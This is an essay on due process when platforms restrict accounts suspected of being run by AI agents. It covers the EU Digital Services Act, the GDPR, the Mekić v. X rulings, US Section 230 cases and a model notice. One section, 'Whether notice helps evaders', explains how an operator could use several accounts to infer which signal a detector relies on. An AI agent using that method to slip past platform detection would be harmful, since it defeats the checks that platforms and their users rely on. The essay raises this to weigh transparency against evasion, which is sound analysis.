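Due process means treating people fairly when someone with power over them takes something away. In American constitutional law, it binds the government. A private platform owes its users a fair procedure only if a statute, a contract or its own promise requires one. A fair procedure for restricting a suspected agent has five elements.

| Element | What the platform does | What goes wrong without it |
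|---|---|---|
| A known rule | Publishes the rule before enforcing it | A seller can't know that a scheduling tool counts as an agent |
| Notice | Tells the user about the restriction | The seller blames poor sales on the price |
| Reasons | Names the rule and the conduct | The seller doesn't know which fact to dispute |
| A chance to answer | Accepts an explanation | The platform never learns about the dictation software |
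| A reviewer who can reverse | Has someone with authority reconsider | The reviewer can only repeat the detector's decision |

When delay would let harm spread, a platform can act first, for example by freezing payments for an hour, and hear the user's side afterwards. Small measures need less. If a site slows a visitor down for a minute, an error message about it is enough notice. A suspended seller who may lose a month's income needs all five elements.

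### Who should receive the notice

The notice should go to the user or operator behind the agent, because they lose the sale or the account and can answer for what the agent did.

The platform should write to the account holder as well as show a message on the page, because an agent may close a pop-up or leave it out of its summary. The customer would then learn only that the task failed. The platform can also send the agent a short error code so that it stops retrying.

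If the agent signs its requests, the platform knows which operator to contact. Suppose a fault makes a company's cloud agent resend messages, and a marketplace blocks the agent for all 10,000 customers who use it. The marketplace should write to the company, because only it can fix the fault, and to the customers, because only they can confirm what they asked the agent to do.

A platform has no contact address for an unsigned visitor without an account, so it can only put the reason and a contact form on the page that refuses access.

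### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act is the EU's main law on how online platforms moderate what users post. Article 14 of the final text (Council of the EU, 2022) requires a platform's terms to describe any restrictions it imposes on what users post, including the role of algorithms and human reviewers. A social network that uses an agent detector to restrict posts therefore has to mention such tools in its terms, though it doesn't have to list the signals they use. It must also enforce its terms in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner".

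Article 17 covers hosting services of any size, meaning services that store information for their users, such as social networks and marketplaces. They must give a user reasons when they remove or demote posts, restrict payments, or suspend an account or part of the service. The reasons must state what the measure is and how long it lasts, the facts behind it, whether software detected the content or made the decision, which law or term applies, and how to appeal. The user must receive them by the day the restriction starts.

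The preamble to the European Union's *Digital Services Act* includes secret measures, such as demotion in rankings and "shadow banning", among restrictions of visibility. Locking an account until its owner passes a human check would probably count as a partial suspension.

Article 17 applies when the platform objects to information the user provided, which leaves a gap that matters for agents. A platform could argue that it restricted an account because of the typing patterns on it, not because of what was posted. This argument is weak when the platform hides the account's posts for breaking a ban on automated posting in its terms. It is stronger when an online shop turns away a shopper as a suspected agent, since the shopper hasn't posted anything.

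Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain, free of charge. The period starts on the day the platform informs them of its decision, so it never starts if the platform shadowbans them without telling them. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform can't leave those decisions entirely to software. If the complaint shows that the user's conduct didn't justify the measure, the platform must reverse it without undue delay.

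Users can also take the dispute to a certified outside body under Article 21, for free or for a nominal fee. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. Its decision doesn't bind the platform, so a suspended seller could win after three months without income and still not get the account back. The seller can go to court at any stage.

Small firms are exempt from Articles 20 and 21, so a small forum doesn't have to run a formal complaint system, but it still has to give reasons.

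Article 23 requires platforms to warn anyone who frequently files manifestly unfounded complaints, and then to stop processing their complaints for a reasonable time. If an operator uses software to file appeals for many fake accounts, this rule helps only if the platform can tell that the same operator runs them.

### Whether a suspected agent falls under the spam exception

Article 17 doesn't require a platform to give reasons in cases of "deceptive high-volume commercial content". According to the preamble, this means content spread by intentionally manipulating the service, for example with bots or fake accounts. An account therefore doesn't fall under the exception just because it uses a bot.

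| Restricted account | Deceptive? | High-volume? | Commercial? | Does the platform owe reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent asks six sellers about a bicycle for its user | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| An agent sends 5,000 people a false investment offer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agents pose as voters in thousands of political posts | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A person dictates ordinary posts | No | No | No | Yes |

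The exception covers only deceptive, high-volume commercial content, so a platform cannot use it just because it suspects that software runs an account. If the illustrative social network restricted every flagged account, it would owe reasons to 24,050 of them even if all the harmful agents were commercial spammers.

The interpretation of this exception affects millions of decisions. *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG en het beroep op gerechtvaardigde belangen*, a Dutch expert opinion by Irion, Leerssen and Metikoš (2025), adds up the measures that X reported for the Netherlands between October 2024 and March 2025. X took about 4.5 million measures under its own terms, and 97% of them were automated actions against platform manipulation and spam. An error rate of 1% in these automated actions would mean about 44,000 mistakes in one country in six months. If X could treat everything in this category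 as exempt, it would owe reasons for only about 3% of its measures.

Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, accepts that courts might one day read the exception more broadly if giving reasons became too great a burden. But Leerssen thinks this is a long way off, because the major platforms seem to comply so poorly with Article 17.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits fully automated decisions that have legal effects or otherwise significantly affect someone (Metikoš, 2023). There are exceptions, such as decisions that are necessary for a contract, but even then the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

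Suspending someone who makes a living on a marketplace would probably count as a significant effect, but slightly reducing a hobbyist's reach for a day might not.

People also have a right to an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet* in February 2025 that this covers how the automated system works and how it reached its result. According to Irion and colleagues, the explanation must go beyond a general description of the algorithm and be understandable to a non-expert, but it need not include the mathematical formula. These rights belong to individuals, so a person can use them when a platform restricts their agent, but a company that operates agents cannot.

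Article 22 may change. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi (2026), reports that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, and that member states later dropped this change from a draft compromise. The wider package was still under negotiation in July 2026.

### Mekić v. X

In October 2023, Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic with about 20,000 followers on X, shared a news report about European plans to scan private chats for images of child abuse. The post contained the Dutch word for child pornography, and X's automated system restricted his whole account. X stopped suggesting his name, left his posts out of search results and hid them from the timelines of people who didn't follow him. X didn't tell him about the restriction, and he found out two days after the post because other users couldn't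 find his account.

X later concluded that the post had broken no rule. Mekić sued without a lawyer under the European small claims procedure. The Amsterdam District Court (2024) ruled on July 5, 2024.

X argued that Article 17 covers restrictions on specific posts, not on a whole account. The court replied that hiding the account also hides the posts. X also argued that it had sent Mekić three messages. The first was an automatic reply that didn't mention a restriction. X couldn't prove that the second had arrived, and the court found it too general anyway. The third came three months after the post and left out how to appeal.

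X's size didn't excuse it either. The court pointed out that the Act imposes additional duties on very large platforms, so X had to make more effort than a small one.

The court found that X had breached Article 17 but refused a formal declaration, because by then Mekić knew the reasons and had not claimed harm from the breach. It did declare that X had breached its contract with him. X's terms let it stop paid services at any time and for any reason, which the court held unfair to consumers. Mekić received $1.87, the part of his subscription that covered the restricted period. The court also ordered X to give him an effective point of contact, with a penalty of €100 for each day of delay.

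A day earlier, the same court had ruled on Mekić's request for his data under the GDPR. It ordered X to explain the automated decision, including the factors behind it, according to Pinsent Masons. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that X faced a penalty of €4,000 a day if it didn't comply.

X handed over notes from its internal moderation system but blacked out large parts as trade secrets. On April 14, 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely ruled against X. By then Mekić had received only about 10% of his data, according to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026).

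ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) explains that the appeal judges read the full notes and assessed each part that X wanted to hide. They rejected general warnings that users would get around X's systems, because X couldn't show how these particular labels would help them do so. But they let X withhold employees' names. They also let X give only the day of each automated action, not the exact time, since bots could exploit knowledge of how fast X's systems respond.

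Public authorities did little to enforce Mekić's rights. The Dutch consumer and market regulator refused his request for enforcement in March 2025, partly because a civil case was already under way, according to two members of parliament. The Dutch state secretary for justice replied that carrying out the appeal ruling was up to the parties (van Bruggen (2026), in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak dat X (Twitter) volledige inzage moet*). Even Mekić, a legal expert, needed two and a half years to win full access, and few sellers would persist that long.

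Damages can be much higher than $1.87. Leerssen reports that Tom Vandendriessche, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, won €27,279 from Meta over wrongful, undisclosed restrictions on his visibility. According to BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices*, the Ghent court found that Meta had not told him about the automated decision-making or the logic behind it.

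Both men could show that a platform had restricted them. Leerssen points out that a small cut in recommendations is much harder to prove, so such cases depend on regulators, auditors and researchers who have access to the platform's data.

### American law

An American in Mekić's position would probably lose. In May 2026, a federal court in Texas dismissed a lawsuit by a paying X subscriber who complained, among other things, that X had limited the reach of his posts. Goldman reports in *Section 230 Ends Lawsuit by Twitter Premium Subscriber* that the court considered the claims clearly barred by Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for decisions about publishing other people's content.

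In *Ryan v. X Corp.*, a California federal court applied Section 230 to a suspension even though the user alleged that an AI system had chosen the account for suspension, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). The court also noted that X's terms allow suspension for "any" or "no" reason (Goldman, in *Suspended Twitter User Loses Lawsuit Due to Section 230*), a power similar to one the Amsterdam court had held unfair.

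Users have also lost suits for breach of contract, as in *Karam v. Meta*, over a Facebook ban (Goldman, *Another Facebook Account Termination, Another Failed Lawsuit*). In *Castronuova v. Meta*, the court held that the First Amendment protects removing accounts too, so a platform may have a constitutional defence even where Section 230 doesn't apply.

Texas's HB 20 requires social networks with more than 50 million monthly users to offer notice and appeals, according to Perkins Coie. In an August brief, the trade group CCIA (2025) argued that these rules burden speech that the First Amendment protects. CCIA also reads them as covering only the removal of posts. If so, they would not help someone whose posts stay online but reach almost nobody.

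American platforms can still promise notice and appeals, and a global platform may find it simpler to use one procedure everywhere. But an American user who sues because the platform didn't keep its promise is unlikely to win.

### How appeals work in practice

Instagram's Account Status page is one of the few tools that tell users about reduced reach. Carolina Are surveyed 100 pole-dancing creators about it using open-ended questions, according to LSE. 65% said the notifications had not improved their experience of Instagram, and 72% said the same about being able to appeal. Some described winning an appeal and then seeing Instagram flag the same content again, while others never learned the result.

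The survey measures satisfaction, not how often Instagram decided correctly, and someone who loses a fair appeal may still be disappointed. The percentages also don't apply to all users, because pole dancers have had unusual trouble with Instagram. In 2019 it apologised for hiding posts under their most popular hashtags. But the complaints do show what a notice should explain, because the creators wanted to know why Instagram had demoted a post and how to fix it. They also didn't want to argue the same case twice.

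In March 2026, after days of complaints about wrongful suspensions, X's Nikita Bier said a bug in a new spam filter had falsely flagged some accounts for roughly 12 hours. He said X had reinstated 99% of them, PiunikaWeb reported on March 14.

Bier gave a percentage but didn't say how many accounts the filter had flagged. If it had flagged 100,000 accounts, 1,000 would still have been waiting. The bug also can't explain every complaint, since one user's account had already been suspended for more than four months.

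Many users received rejections seconds after appealing, and X restored most of the accounts after it found the bug. The appeals therefore seem to have done little to correct the mistake. A sudden rise in appeals can warn a platform about a faulty filter, but only if the platform reviews the appeals before rejecting them.

PiunikaWeb (2026) later looked through forum threads by people who had recovered suspended X accounts. Several had succeeded on about their fifth appeal, some after X had said it could not restore the account. One person was still waiting after 23 appeals. These people chose to post, so their stories don't show the usual success rate. But if persistence matters more than evidence, the system favours harmful operators, because software can file five appeals for each of a thousand accounts, while an innocent person may give up after two.

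Appeals can also work quickly. During a bot sweep in July 2026, one user X had wrongly flagged asked for a review and regained the account about 12 hours later, according to Search Engine Journal.

Across the EU, platforms reversed 30% of the decisions that users appealed, so appeals do correct many mistakes. But X suspended about 800 million accounts in one year for manipulation and spam, according to evidence to British MPs that PiunikaWeb cites. If only one in a thousand of those suspensions were wrong, X would need to correct about 800,000.

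### Whether notice helps evaders

Techdirt argues that Article 17 forces sites to explain themselves to trolls and effectively outlaws shadowbans against malicious users. This objection groups together kinds of information that differ greatly in how much they help an evader.

| What the platform discloses | Example | Use to an innocent user | Use to an evader |
|---|---|---|---|
| The restriction | "We have limited your messages" | Can ask for a review | Learns that the detector caught this account |
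| The rule and the conduct | "Register your agent. You sent 40 sellers the same question" | Can dispute the facts or register | Learns which conduct to avoid |
| The signals | "You held every key for almost exactly 53 milliseconds" | Little more, without an expert's help | Learns what to imitate |

Only the signals directly reveal how the detector works, but an operator with several accounts can learn something from notice alone. Suppose a detector relies on one of 16 habits, such as pasting text. If the platform names the habit, the operator can learn it from one restricted account. If the platform only gives notice, the operator can open four accounts and give each a different selection of habits, so that no two habits appear in the same combination of accounts. Four accounts allow 2<sup>4</sup>, or 16, combinations, so the operator can identify the habit from which accounts receive notices.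 A real detector combines many signals and makes mistakes, so this would take many more accounts.

A capable operator learns almost nothing new from notice of a restriction like Mekić's, because search tests already reveal it. The operator would learn more from notice of a slight demotion, but innocent users can't detect that kind of restriction either, so they need notice even more.

Irion and colleagues considered a similar objection from X to releasing its moderation notes. They argue that such notes record what the system did, not how it detected a violation. Reconstructing a modern detector would take repeated, large-scale analysis, and the results would soon be out of date. They also expect many malicious users to avoid requesting their data, because X can ask them to prove who they are. That deterrent wouldn't apply to automatic notices, which go to every restricted account.

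These arguments are reasonable, but neither side has measured how much sooner operators evade a detector when a platform notifies them. A platform could measure this by varying how much detail it gives to accounts that it has confirmed as harmful and that fall under the spam exception, then comparing how soon their operators return.

A platform can usually tell a user what conduct raised suspicion without revealing the signals it uses to detect agents. When the suspicion comes entirely from typing patterns, there is no other conduct to describe, so the notice can give a general category, such as "the way text was entered". That is enough for a user to explain that they dictated the text, and it tells people who run agents little new, because published research already shows that websites measure typing.

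### Delayed notice and confidential review

Where Article 17 applies, a platform can't restrict an account now and explain later. If it needs time to look for an operator's other accounts, it can delay the restriction itself, watch the accounts for three days, then restrict them all and send every notice on the same day. The operator then learns less about which action exposed the accounts. But the harm continues for those three days, so this doesn't suit an agent that is stealing money.

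Outside the EU, a platform could restrict an account first and notify the user three days later. Under the losses assumed earlier for shadowbans, an innocent user would lose 2.4 units during the delay, compared with at least 48 if they didn't notice a shadowban for 60 days. The delay needs a fixed limit, because otherwise the platform could keep extending it and make the shadowban permanent.

A platform can keep its detection signals confidential and still have them reviewed. It tells the user which rule it applied and to what conduct, while an outside reviewer sees everything and checks whether the evidence supports the suspicion. The Amsterdam appeal judges did much the same when they read X's full notes. An auditor could also examine a random sample of restrictions, including those of users who never appealed.

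The reviewer needs a right to see the evidence, because platforms have often failed to give Appeals Centre Europe what it needed to review suspensions. Confidential review also can't replace notice, because an auditor may confirm that an account's typing patterns resembled an agent's without knowing that the owner uses dictation.

### A model notice

Suppose a marketplace allows AI agents if their users register them and accept responsibility. Its detector flags an account on March 3, and the marketplace limits the account's messages. It could send the owner this notice.

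> From March 3 to March 17, you can message up to five new sellers a day. You can buy, sell and reply to messages as usual. We think an AI agent may be using your account, but we are not sure. Rule 7 allows agents if you register them. On March 3, your account sent 40 sellers the same question within two minutes. Our software detected this and set the limit. No member of staff has looked at it yet. You can reply by choosing one of the answers below. A member of staff who can lift the limit will respond within two working days. If we miss that deadline, we will lift the limit until we have decided. If you don't answer, the limit will still end on March 17. If we find new evidence and want to extend it, we will send you a new notice. You can make a free complaint until September 3. You can also go to an independent dispute body or to court.

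The marketplace should put the full notice inside the account and use email only to ask the owner to log in. In March 2026, fraudsters sent "Content Violation" emails in X's name, with an appeal button meant to steal login details (Okoth, 2026).

Each answer should lead to a different response.

| Answer | What the marketplace does |
|---|---|
| "I sent these messages myself" | Accepts a short explanation, such as dictation or copying and pasting, without asking for medical proof. It lifts the limit unless there is other evidence of harm, and records the explanation so that the same habit doesn't trigger another limit |
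| "Yes, this is my agent" | Asks the owner to register the agent and choose what it may do, then lifts the limit. The owner gets no penalty for a first failure to register |
| "My agent and I both use this account" | Registers the agent for its tasks and doesn't label the whole account as automated |
| "I don't recognise these messages" | Logs out every device, helps the owner secure the account and treats the owner as a possible victim |
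| "I'm not sure" | Shows the owner the messages and offers help from a person |

A fraudster can falsely claim to have typed the messages. The marketplace risks little by accepting this claim once, because doing so lifts only a message limit and the marketplace can still act on complaints from sellers. Before lifting a suspension for suspected fraud, it should ask for more evidence, such as confirmation from the bank that issued the card.

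Users must be able to answer "Yes, this is my agent" without being penalized for it. Otherwise, honest users would choose the first answer, just as operators hide their agents from sites that block declared ones. Registering an agent shouldn't excuse harm, however. If the 40 messages contained a false payment link, the marketplace should act on the link, whether the owner or an agent sent it.
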